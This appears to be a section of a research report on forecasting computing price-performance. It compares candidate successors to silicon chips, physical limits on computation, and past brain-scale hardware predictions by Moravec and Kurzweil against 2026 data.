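Stacking transistors can make a chip much denser without giving the buyer more transistors for the money. Suppose that stacking puts 1.7 times as many transistors on a wafer, but the extra steps raise the wafer's cost by 50% and reduce the share of transistors that end up in working chips from 80% to 70%. The number of working transistors per dollar is then multiplied by 1.7 × (0.70 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 1.5, or 0.99. These numbers are invented because no manufacturer has yet sold a processor made of stacked transistors. Costs usually fall as a factory gains experience, so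 the first generation may be a poor guide to later ones.

Heat is another constraint. If IBM's design doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre and each does 70% more work per joule, the chip gives off about 18% more heat per square millimetre at the same speed. Using the new transistors for extra speed instead would produce even more heat. Designers might have to run a stacked chip more slowly than its individual transistors allow.

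### Imec's plan to 2038

Imec's roadmap of the chip generations it expects is a plan for coordinating research across the industry, and most of the technology in its later years does not exist yet. For each generation, the 2026 version gives the gate pitch and the height of a standard cell, the small block from which designers assemble logic circuits. Multiplying the two gives a measure of the cell's area (Always Be Curious, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026).

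| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch in nanometres | Cell height in nanometres | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nanometres") | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 ("0.3 nanometres") | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two dimensions. Density rises about 3.2-fold in 12 years, which means it doubles every seven years and increases tenfold in about 23. Most of the improvement comes from shorter cells, which stacking makes possible. The gate pitch stays at about 42 nanometres for three generations and shrinks by less than a fifth overall.

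At the rate in the opening example, computing per dollar would grow about 117-fold in those 12 years. Even if a square millimetre of chip cost the same in 2038 as it does now, density would contribute only a factor of 3.2. The remaining factor of 36 would have to come from faster transistors, better designs, lower profit margins and other sources. Imec's plan is consistent with continued growth in computing per dollar, but does not by itself support the recent rate.

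Imec also plans to put fast memory into the layer of silicon that connects a processor to its neighbours. It expects this memory to reach 300 megabits per square millimetre by about 2041, with a data rate of 2 terabytes per second per square millimetre. An area of 1,600 square millimetres, roughly that of today's largest two-die AI chips, would hold 60 gigabytes and deliver 3,200 terabytes per second, compared with 8 terabytes per second for the B200's memory. Memory access takes up so much of the running time of brain simulations that this could help them more than a 3.2-fold increase in density would, although 60 gigabytes is a small fraction of what a human-scale network needs.

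### How earlier roadmaps fared

In February 2023, imec's *Smaller, better, faster* forecast the 0.2-nanometre generation by 2036, 13 years later. By May 2026, the expected date had moved to about 2041, 15 years away. A second imec roadmap from 2026, described in Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034*, gives 2043 as the date for finishing development, not for starting production.

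Stacked transistors have been delayed too. Imec once expected the first ones in 2028, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. Imec's 2026 roadmaps put them in the early 2030s or 2034.

Imec was more accurate about technology that was close to production. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reported that Imec expected nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds several thin strips of silicon, to arrive with the 2-nanometre generation in 2024. They reached mass production in that generation about a year late. Imec also expected factories to start using more precise printing machines, called High-NA EUV, in 2025 or 2026. Intel accepted the first commercial model in December 2025, but the 2026 roadmap introduces the machines only with the A14 generation in 2028.

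Industry forecasts have also been too pessimistic. *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) describes a 2015 industry roadmap under which further shrinking would become uneconomic by 2021, but density would keep rising as manufacturers layered transistors vertically. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors after 2021, and vertical layering has still not reached commercial logic chips. Forecasters using these roadmaps should probably allow a year or two of error for the next generation and at least five years for technologies still in the laboratory.

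### Two-dimensional materials

A transistor is off when its gate stops current from flowing through the channel between its two ends. As the channel gets shorter, current leaks through more easily. A thinner channel gives the gate better control, but very thin silicon conducts poorly. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* identifies this as a problem for channels less than 10 nanometres long. Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide form layers less than a nanometre thick that still conduct well, so they could make shorter channels practical.

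In June 2026 imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, presented n-type and p-type transistors of this kind, built on a standard 300-millimetre wafer at a gate pitch of 50 nanometres. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026), 94% of the transistors worked, meaning that each one's highest current was more than 100,000 times its lowest. The researchers made tungsten contacts in the wafer, placed the thin material on top, and then added the gate. The p-type transistors performed almost as well as the best laboratory devices, which matters because p-type versions have usually been much worse than n-type ones.

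This was an important step towards manufacturing, but the transistors were no denser than silicon ones. Their pitch was 50 nanometres, slightly larger than the 48 nanometres of current 2-nanometre chips. Their shortest channels were 28 nanometres long, well above the length at which the new materials should outperform silicon.

*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, January 2026) reviews the remaining difficulties with 2D materials. Growing the best films can require temperatures above 800°C, so engineers often grow them elsewhere and transfer them to the wafer, which can tear or contaminate them. The contacts between the metal and the film also have too much resistance at the low voltages that commercial chips use. Manufacturers normally control silicon transistors by firing atoms of other elements into them, but this badly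 damages a film one layer thick, and no reliable substitute exists. Imec does not expect to use these materials in logic chips until the 2040s.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre across. Electrons pass through it with little scattering, so a nanotube transistor could switch quickly at low voltage. Making billions of tubes alike is difficult. About a third of the tubes grown conduct like a metal and cannot switch off. Engineers have to remove these and lay the rest in dense, parallel rows.

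In 2019 engineers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors and ran simple programs on it. They designed its circuits to tolerate some metallic tubes. More recently, a team at Peking University combined nanotubes with vertical stacking. TrendForce reports that the team's stacked inverters worked at supply voltages from 0.2 to 1 volt, and that the team used the design to make several kinds of logic gate, a memory cell and a five-stage ring oscillator, which needs only ten transistors. These are good results for individual devices, but nanotubes remain much further from production than Kurzweil's confidence in 2005 suggested.

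### Multiplying with light

Most AI programs mainly multiply matrices, and light can do part of this efficiently. An optical chip encodes each input number in the strength or timing of a light beam. The beam passes through a component that weakens or shifts it by an amount representing a weight. This multiplies the input by the weight. A detector then adds up the light from several beams.

The main use of energy in optical matrix multiplication is converting numbers between electronic and optical form. Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N × N matrix takes N² multiplications but only about 2N conversions, N on the way in and N on the way out. If each conversion uses energy E, the conversion energy per multiplication is 2E/N, which falls as the matrix grows. Noise and small manufacturing errors limit how large and precise an optical matrix can be.

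In 2025 the company Lightmatter published results from an optical processor that ran image classifiers and a language model with good accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. The B200 performs roughly 2.5 trillion per watt, also at 16 bits. The results show that optical processors can run real AI programs, but not that they can yet do so using less energy than electronic chips. An optical chip also needs ordinary memory and electronics for everything except the matrix multiplications. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that sending a signal over short distances takes more energy by light than by wire.

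### Computing inside memory

In-memory computing tries to avoid moving data at all. Engineers arrange memory cells in a grid and store each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through the cell. Applying a voltage V_j to each input wire produces a current on each output wire of

I_i = G_i1 × V_1 + G_i2 × V_2 + … + G_in × V_n

where G_ij is the conductance of the cell connecting input j to output i. Each cell multiplies because current equals conductance times voltage, and each wire adds because currents flowing into it combine. The grid therefore multiplies a whole matrix in one step without reading out any weights.

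An IBM chip from 2023 used 35 million cells of phase-change memory, which stores values in a material whose conductance depends on how its atoms are arranged. The chip ran speech-recognition networks at up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, although other hardware did some of the processing. Nvidia's B200 achieves about 10 trillion per watt with 4-bit numbers, so IBM's result was impressive for a chip made with a much older manufacturing process.

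The approach suits brain simulation in principle because most of a simulated brain is synaptic weights. But at one cell per synapse, 10^14 synapses would need almost 3 million of these chips. The stored values also drift over time, and reading the output currents requires converters that use considerable space and energy. The grid is also inefficient for sparse wiring because it has a cell for every possible connection between its inputs and outputs, and most pairs of neurons in a brain are not connected.

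### Superconducting and reversible circuits

A superconductor carries current without resistance, usually within a few degrees of absolute zero. Superconducting circuits use Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors, to control tiny units of magnetic flux that represent bits. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that such circuits could switch at hundreds of gigahertz and that researchers had built simple microprocessors from them by 2002.

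In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit superconducting processor with more than 20,000 Josephson junctions. They estimated that superconducting logic of this kind would use about 80 times less energy than advanced silicon transistors, even including the power for cooling. However, a buyer would also have to pay for the refrigerator. Josephson junctions are also much larger than modern transistors, and superconducting memory holds far less data than conventional memory in the same area, which is an especially serious problem for a brain simulation.

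Reversible circuits save energy by recycling electrical charge. An ordinary circuit wastes about half of C × V² each time it charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V. If the voltage instead rises slowly over a time T, the loss is about (RC/T) × C × V², where R is the resistance, so taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. The circuit can later return most of the stored energy to its power supply.

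Reversible computing could make a computer cheaper to run but more expensive to buy. If a reversible chip works ten times more slowly, the buyer needs ten of them to get the same FLOP/s. The price-performance figures in most forecasts include the purchase price but not the electricity, so the chip would look worse by that measure. The best reversible circuits in 2008 still lost about 100 times the theoretical minimum energy. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing demonstrated that a silicon test chip could recover some of its energy, but the chip is still far from a processor that competes on total cost.

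### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain's organisation. They have many small cores, each of which stores the states of its neurons and synapses in its own memory, and most of the computing happens only when a spike arrives. Most use ordinary silicon transistors, so they do not need a new manufacturing process.

Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 780, which together would use up to 2 megawatts. The 4,200 B200s needed to store that many synapses in the previous section's example would use about 4 megawatts. The two estimates assume different amounts of memory per synapse, so the real difference in power could be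 larger or smaller.

Halving power use would be useful but not transformative, and neuromorphic chips have no market price from which to calculate FLOP/s per dollar. They are also less convenient than GPUs for the matrix programs behind current AI, so they have not had the huge sales that pay for rapid GPU development. Their advantage should be greatest for tasks with few spikes, so they are better suited to simulating brains than to most commercial work.

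### Why quantum computers do not speed up ordinary arithmetic

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers called amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them. Measuring the qubits returns only n bits, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes. Even if one operation is thought of as 2^n calculations at once, measurement loses nearly all of their results.

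A quantum program is faster than a classical one only if it can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Programmers know how to do this for some suitably structured problems, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. The best quantum method for searching N possibilities without any clues takes about the square root of N steps instead of N. Multiplying two numbers or adding a synaptic weight to a voltage has no similar structure that a quantum program could exploit.

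A simulation that reports the states of 10^11 neurons must output at least 10^11 bits, so a quantum computer would have to measure at least 10^11 qubits, whatever algorithm it used. Quantum operations are also slower than those of ordinary chips and need many extra qubits to correct errors. A quantum computer might help scientists model the chemistry of a protein in a synapse, but progress in quantum computing cannot simply be added to a trend in FLOP/s per dollar.

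### How far each technology has come

| Technology | Stage reached | Demonstrated gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked transistors (CFET) | Inverters and a circuit of about 1,000 transistors | Pairs fit in less area; IBM reports almost twice the density of its 2021 chip | Failure rates, wafer cost and heat |
| Stacked silicon layers | Three layers of 625 transistors | Up to three times less area | Large circuits and cost untested |
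| Two-dimensional materials | Transistors on a 300-millimetre wafer, 94% working | None yet over production silicon | Film damage, contacts and control of electrical properties |
| Carbon nanotubes | Processor of more than 14,000 transistors | Stacked inverters that work at 0.2 volts | Purity and placement of tubes |
| Optical matrix multiplication | Processor that runs real AI models | None yet in operations per watt | Conversion to and from electronics |
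| In-memory computing | Chip with 35 million analog memory cells | Efficiency similar to the B200's, from a much older process | Drift, converters and capacity |
| Superconducting logic | 4-bit processor | Estimated 80-fold energy saving, including cooling | Refrigeration and scarce memory |
| Reversible silicon logic | Test chips | Partial recovery of energy | Slow operation, so more chips per FLOP/s |
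| Neuromorphic chips | Research system with 1.15 billion neurons | Perhaps half the power of GPUs for storing a brain-sized network | Small market and unfamiliar software |
| Quantum computers | Experimental machines | Faster methods for certain problems | No general speed-up for arithmetic |

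## Physical limits and the argument from many candidate routes

The forecast depends on continued improvements, but not on the success of any particular laboratory device. If price-performance keeps growing tenfold every 5.8 years, a dollar of hardware will buy about 1,900 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2026. Physics limits how much of that increase engineers can achieve.

### The fastest possible computer

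A computer works by changing from one physical state to another that a measurement could tell apart from the first. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change, and the minimum is shorter for systems with more energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least

Δt = πħ / 2E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to one kilogram of matter. Its total energy, mc², is 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Parallelism does not raise it, because dividing the energy among a thousand processors makes each one a thousand times slower.

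Hans Bremermann had made a rougher calculation in 1962. According to Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), his formula gives 1.36 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle.

A computer at this limit would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, and correcting its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. For ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimated 10^40 operations per second, which is still 10^15 times the roadmap's figure for simulating the brain's metabolism. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. At tenfold growth every 5.8 years, reaching 10^40 would take more than 140 years, so these limits are almost no help in forecasting computing power in the 2040s.

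### How much better conventional chips can get

Energy sets a much nearer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many FLOP a conventional digital chip could ever perform per joule. They divided the energy for one FLOP into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

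Here Q is the heat from one transistor switching, N is the number of switches per FLOP (each of which also charges a wire), C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of wire charged, and V is the supply voltage.

They gave each quantity a range. For Q, they started from Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit and multiplied it by about ten or more, because a transistor that used so little energy to switch would make too many errors. For N, they started from an efficient circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which has about 300 transistors, perhaps 30 of which switch in a given operation. They allowed up to 3,000 switches to cover control circuits. They let the voltage fall as low as 0.1 volts, from about 0.7 today. With every quantity in the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP.

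Drawing many random combinations from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14. NVIDIA's H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. This estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement ranges from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

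The B200 has already used some of that room, leaving about a 116-fold improvement in efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 1.57 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, conventional chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2035. If it doubles every 2.7 years, the slower rate that Ho and colleagues cite for 32-bit arithmetic, they would reach it around 2043. The limit could therefore matter within the period the forecasts cover.

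Others expect much less improvement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) puts conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their limit. *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022) cites an industry roadmap in which efficiency only doubles by 2037. *Industry perspective* (2025) also reports a projected doubling over a dozen years, but Frank and Edwards wrote it on behalf of Vaire Computing, which is developing an alternative to conventional chips.

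The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The lower figures are for individual transistors and gates, while Ho and colleagues count whole arithmetic operations. They estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per multiplication as a minimal circuit needs, so designers could save energy even if transistors stopped improving. But their range also includes transistors packed far more tightly than any roadmap plans. Its optimistic end assumes a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, while industry expects 38 nanometres in 2037. Their central estimate is probably better read as a ceiling than as a prediction.

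Energy costs have had little effect on price-performance so far. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became ten times cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient, the electricity would cost as much as the chip, and further cuts in chip prices would help buyers less and less.

How much this matters depends on how much computing power it takes to match the brain. At the central limit for 16-bit arithmetic, a machine performing 10^16 FLOP/s would use 34 watts. One performing 10^21 FLOP/s would use 3.4 megawatts, which costs about $340 an hour at the same electricity price.

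### Computing without erasing information

Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing, which could exceed their limit because it avoids erasing information. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the logical AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

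A long calculation leaves behind a huge number of intermediate results, and Landauer thought these would fill the memory and make reversible computing useless. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them. The computer runs the program forward, copies the answer, and then runs the program backward, which returns its working memory to the starting state. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), this doubles the running time. Later methods use less memory or time, but the guarantees that apply to all computations are weak. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites proofs that any computation can be made reversible with either a quadratic increase in memory or an exponential increase in time.

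The circuits must also recycle their electrical charge. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, adds two terms to the previous section's formula for the energy they lose:

E(T) ≈ (RC/T) × C × V² + E0 + P × T

The first term is the earlier formula, with the same symbols. E0 is a fixed loss, and P is the power that leaks continuously. Because the leak lasts for the whole time T, slowing the circuit below a certain speed wastes more energy.

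Thornton also explains why reversibility would be useful long before chips approach Landauer's limit. When one of these circuits erases a bit, it loses all the energy stored on the wire, which is about a million times that limit. To recover that energy, the circuit has to undo the calculation that produced the bit. Besides the loss of speed, the main drawbacks are about twice as many transistors and a power supply whose voltage rises and falls in several carefully timed phases.

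At current prices, a reversible chip would cost more than it saves in electricity. Suppose it uses a tenth of the energy per operation but runs ten times more slowly and needs twice the transistors. Matching the speed of one H100 would then take 20 times as many transistors. If the price rises in proportion, the buyer pays $600,000 instead of $30,000 to save $2,700 of electricity. For the reversible chip to be cheaper overall, the price of hardware would have to fall about 200-fold relative to electricity.

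Even advocates of reversible computing accept much of this. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, called reversible circuits made from ordinary transistors "arguably too slow" to improve overall costs soon, and said such circuits would need much cheaper transistors that leak less. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) leaves open the possibility that reversible computing will never reduce total costs.

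The case for reversible computing is better for very large machines, where heat is hard to remove. An irreversible computer can only work as fast as heat can escape through its surface. Earley showed that the speed of a reversible computer can grow with the square root of the product of its surface area and volume. Making both machines ten times larger in every dimension would speed up the irreversible one 100-fold and the reversible one about 316-fold. According to Quanta Magazine, slower, cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would save space and shorten the distances data must travel. These advantages would help data centres more than $1,000 computers.

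### What the 20-watt brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts at body temperature, so no law of physics can require more power than that to do what a brain does.

The brain stores information where it uses it. Its cells connect in three dimensions and each sends few signals per second, so the brain's example does not show that a manufactured chip can match it. The brain also grows rather than being manufactured, so it offers no evidence about what a factory would charge for something similar.

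The brain's 20 watts is not a minimum either. Sandberg calls the energy use of brain computation "merely a proof of existence" and thinks artificial intelligence might need far less. He points out that a person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, millions of times more than the computer.

Pessimistic estimates can go out of date quickly. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer matching the human mind would need over 10 trillion watts, and that chips would take about 120 years to become as efficient as the brain. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's power figure implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the efficiency of the average computer then in use. B200 chips could perform that many 16-bit operations per second on about 160 megawatts, less than a sixty-thousandth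 of the power Krauss estimated.

### Eight routes with a 10% chance each

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eight possible successors to silicon chips. Someone who doubts each one might still expect at least one to work. If each has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. Hager, Hill and Yelick (2015), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Next Generation Computing*, made a similar argument for funding many radical ideas. They compared the ideas to start-ups, most of which fail while a few change an industry.

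The 10% is only an illustration, but the assumption of independence is a real weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an obstacle that would block all eight routes. If each route still has a 10% chance overall, it must have a 20% chance when the obstacle is absent. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^8), or 42%. A more likely obstacle reduces it further:

| Chance of a shared obstacle | Each route's chance if there is no obstacle | Chance that at least one succeeds |
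|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 42% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, having eight routes is no better than having one.

Frank thinks physics provides such an obstacle. Every device that erases information faces Landauer's limit, so he expects any irreversible successor to improve on the last silicon chips by only a modest factor. That would rule out indefinite growth, but it might not prevent a forecast for the 2040s from coming true, since even a tenfold gain would provide 5.8 years of growth.

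Frank also writes that reversible computing lost support around 2000 because silicon was improving so fast. A new technology had to beat the chips already on sale and any that appeared before it was ready. If silicon stalls, every alternative becomes more competitive at once. This supports Kurzweil's view that successors emerge when they are needed, though it doesn't show whether they will arrive quickly enough to avoid a gap.

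For the forecast to hold, a working device must also arrive in time and be cheap enough. Suppose each route has a 10% chance of working, a 50% chance of arriving in time if it works, and a 50% chance of being cheap enough if it does both. Each route then has a 2.5% chance of meeting all three conditions. The chance that at least one of eight independent routes does so is 18%, compared with a 57% chance that at least one works. The successful technology must also keep improving. If it makes computing ten times cheaper and then stops, it delays the end of growth only by the time one tenfold improvement normally takes.

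### Gains that multiply and gains that compete

Some routes can be combined so that their gains multiply, without replacing silicon. Under Imec's roadmap, chips would be 3.2 times as dense by 2038. Raising the average chip to the price-performance of Google's TPU would multiply the gain by about 2.6. If a square millimetre of silicon costs no more than it does now, the combined gain is a factor of 8.3, equal to a little over five years of growth. Programs that work with 1-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones would gain a further factor of 4 to 10.

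Other routes are substitutes, so their gains do not multiply. Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials are both candidates for the channel of a future transistor, which needs only one. If both succeed, manufacturers will choose the better one. Optical chips and in-memory computing are likewise alternative ways to multiply matrices. Having several substitutes makes it more likely that one will work, but it does not make growth faster in the way that complementary improvements do.

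A count of promising technologies therefore cannot provide a growth rate. A forecaster would need to know which bottleneck each one removes.

### Factories, researchers and demand

Economic obstacles could affect many routes at once. Frank put the cost of a leading chip factory at around $10 billion in 2017. An expensive factory can still make cheap chips if it produces enough of them, but fewer companies can afford to build one. Stacked transistors, nanotubes and two-dimensional materials would all depend on such factories, so they share this risk even though their physics differs.

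Progress also takes more people than it used to. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips required over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. If the pattern continues, doubling density at the same rate until 2045 will take about 3.6 times as many researchers as in 2026. The industry can pay for this while its sales grow quickly, but if sales level off, progress will slow even if there is no physical limit.

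The recent surge in spending on AI chips is the best argument that large buyers will fund the next technology. Frank guessed that the research, development and training needed for reversible computing would cost well into the billions of dollars, an amount the largest buyers could afford.

It is less clear whether they would spend it that way. Frank recalls that in the early 2000s science agencies expected industry to fund reversible computing, while most companies considered it too radical. In 2018 he wrote that chipmakers had committed nearly all their research money to the next few generations of silicon. Buyers who need chips next year also have reason to favour small improvements. Funding also depends on AI, so disappointing AI revenue could reduce it for every route at once.

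### The sceptics' estimate for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* that rapid progress is unlikely. They estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They reached this figure by dividing the outcome into ten steps, giving each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplying the probabilities.

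Two of their steps concern hardware. They gave a 16% chance that running an AI equivalent to one human worker would cost under $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that industry could then build enough chips and power plants. If both were certain, their overall estimate would rise only to 5.4%, so much of their pessimism comes from software, robots, regulation and war.

Their pessimism about cost depends more on their estimate of the brain's computing than on their forecast for chips. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, or 36% a year. That rate is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for 2023 to 2025, so the forecast is cautious but not far from the record. But they put the brain's computing at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith thought 10^15 was probably enough.

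The cost of chips depends heavily on how much computing power the AI needs. At the average price-performance of late 2025, chips that can perform 10^16 FLOP/s cost about $114,000. Over five years of continuous use, including electricity, that comes to about $3 an hour, well below $25. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the cost is about $30,000 an hour, and a 100-fold improvement would still leave it at $300. These figures assume peak performance and exclude the rest of the machine. The sceptics allowed for uncertainty about the computing power needed by giving an 80% chance that it would be within four powers of ten of the brain's figure, in either direction. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's estimate should give the cost step a much higher probability than 16%.

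Multiplying ten probabilities has the opposite weakness to the argument from eight routes. The result can be too low if the list omits alternatives to the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they defined the steps broadly enough to cover different algorithms and designs. Their one firm assumption is that any such AI in 2043 will run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories. This is reasonable for 2043 because the laboratory alternatives are so far from production, but it is less so for later dates.

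### Whether past transitions are a fair sample

Optimists can point to obstacles that engineers have overcome. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of processors' power use. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy. Part of the reason was the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised strip of silicon and cuts leakage by orders of magnitude.

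Kurzweil's history contains four successful handovers between technologies. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance of another success after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 83% for four successes in four attempts. The estimate falls to 71% if the end of rising clock speeds counts as a failure, since no successor restored the old rate of growth. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because Kurzweil chose the machines with hindsight.

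Earlier technologies also had much more room to improve. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*, a paper from the 1990s, reported that the energy per operation had fallen tenfold every five years since 1940, and projected that it would reach about the level of Landauer's limit within 20 years. Chips are still about a million times above that limit, according to Thornton, so the trend slowed well before then. By that trend, engineers replacing vacuum tubes with transistors in the late 1950s had about 12 powers of ten of improvement left, while conventional chips have about two, according to Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

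The most recent transition, to accelerators, differed from the ones in Kurzweil's account in that silicon remained the material and the gains came from using it in new ways. In 2015 Hager and colleagues described specialised chips as the safe part of their portfolio, and also recommended lower precision and stacking memory close to processors. All three are now standard in AI hardware, while the quantum and brain-inspired machines they listed among the riskier ideas have contributed almost nothing to FLOP/s per dollar.

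## Published arrival dates compared with 2026 hardware

Forecasters have published dates for brain-scale hardware since the 1980s, and enough of those dates have passed to check them. By Epoch AI's average, $1,000 worth of AI chips could do about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision at the end of 2025, up from 3.5 × 10^13 in early 2023. These figures express computing power per dollar rather than the speed of a real $1,000 machine, because datacentre chips cost far more than that. An H100, which does about 10^15 FLOP/s, cost around $26,000.

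### Moravec's cheap machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. AI chips had passed that level by early 2023.

Ten years later Moravec raised the requirement to 10^14 and still expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s. He set the price at about $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that requirement, but he saw no reason to use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do one person's work.

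If price-performance kept growing at 49% a year, $1,000 of chips reached 10^14 FLOP/s in the spring of 2026. Adjusting for inflation makes the date earlier, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now. Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore about right, although he counted instructions on ordinary computers and the modern figure is peak arithmetic speed on specialised chips.

Moravec soon became more cautious. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, noted that by 2009 he had lengthened his forecast to 20 or 30 years. The article she quoted also appears as Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), and counting from that year gives 2028 to 2038. But he had already lengthened his forecast by 1999, when he predicted a wait of 30 or 40 years in an earlier version of *Rise of the Robots*, which gives 2029 to 2039.

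He made this change without adjusting his growth data to match. In the 1999 article, computing per dollar doubles every year and a typical PC has a millionth of the brain's computing power. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so the wait should have been about 20 years. A wait of 30 or 40 years assumes a doubling every 18 months to two years, as in earlier decades.

### Kurzweil's missed dates

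In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) expected a personal "neural computer" to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2012. He started from a specialised machine that was 150 million times too slow and assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, quadrupling total power. The speed of individual processors stopped rising in the mid-2000s, which removed one of these two sources of growth. With one doubling every 18 months instead of two, the same calculation gives 2033.

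Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* forecast that a $4,000 device would meet the same requirement in 2019. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) lowered the requirement to 10^16 and the price to $1,000, and changed the date to 2023. In early 2023, $1,000 bought nearly 300 times less computing power than he had forecast.

The 2005 date comes from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. For calculations per second per $1,000, it is

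S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula puts the year in an exponent inside another exponent, so the growth rate keeps rising. It gives about 10^17 for the start of 2026, more than a thousand times the actual figure. It also implies that computing per dollar is by then growing tenfold every 2.9 years, about twice as fast as Epoch AI's measured rate.

Kurzweil's later data also show slower growth. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. His formula had predicted a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

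He nevertheless considers his forecasts on schedule, partly because he has lowered the requirement to 10^14. In an interview with Science Friday, he gave the latest price-performance as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. That meets the new requirement but is only about 1/74 of the old one. The figure is also for the best machine available rather than the average one.

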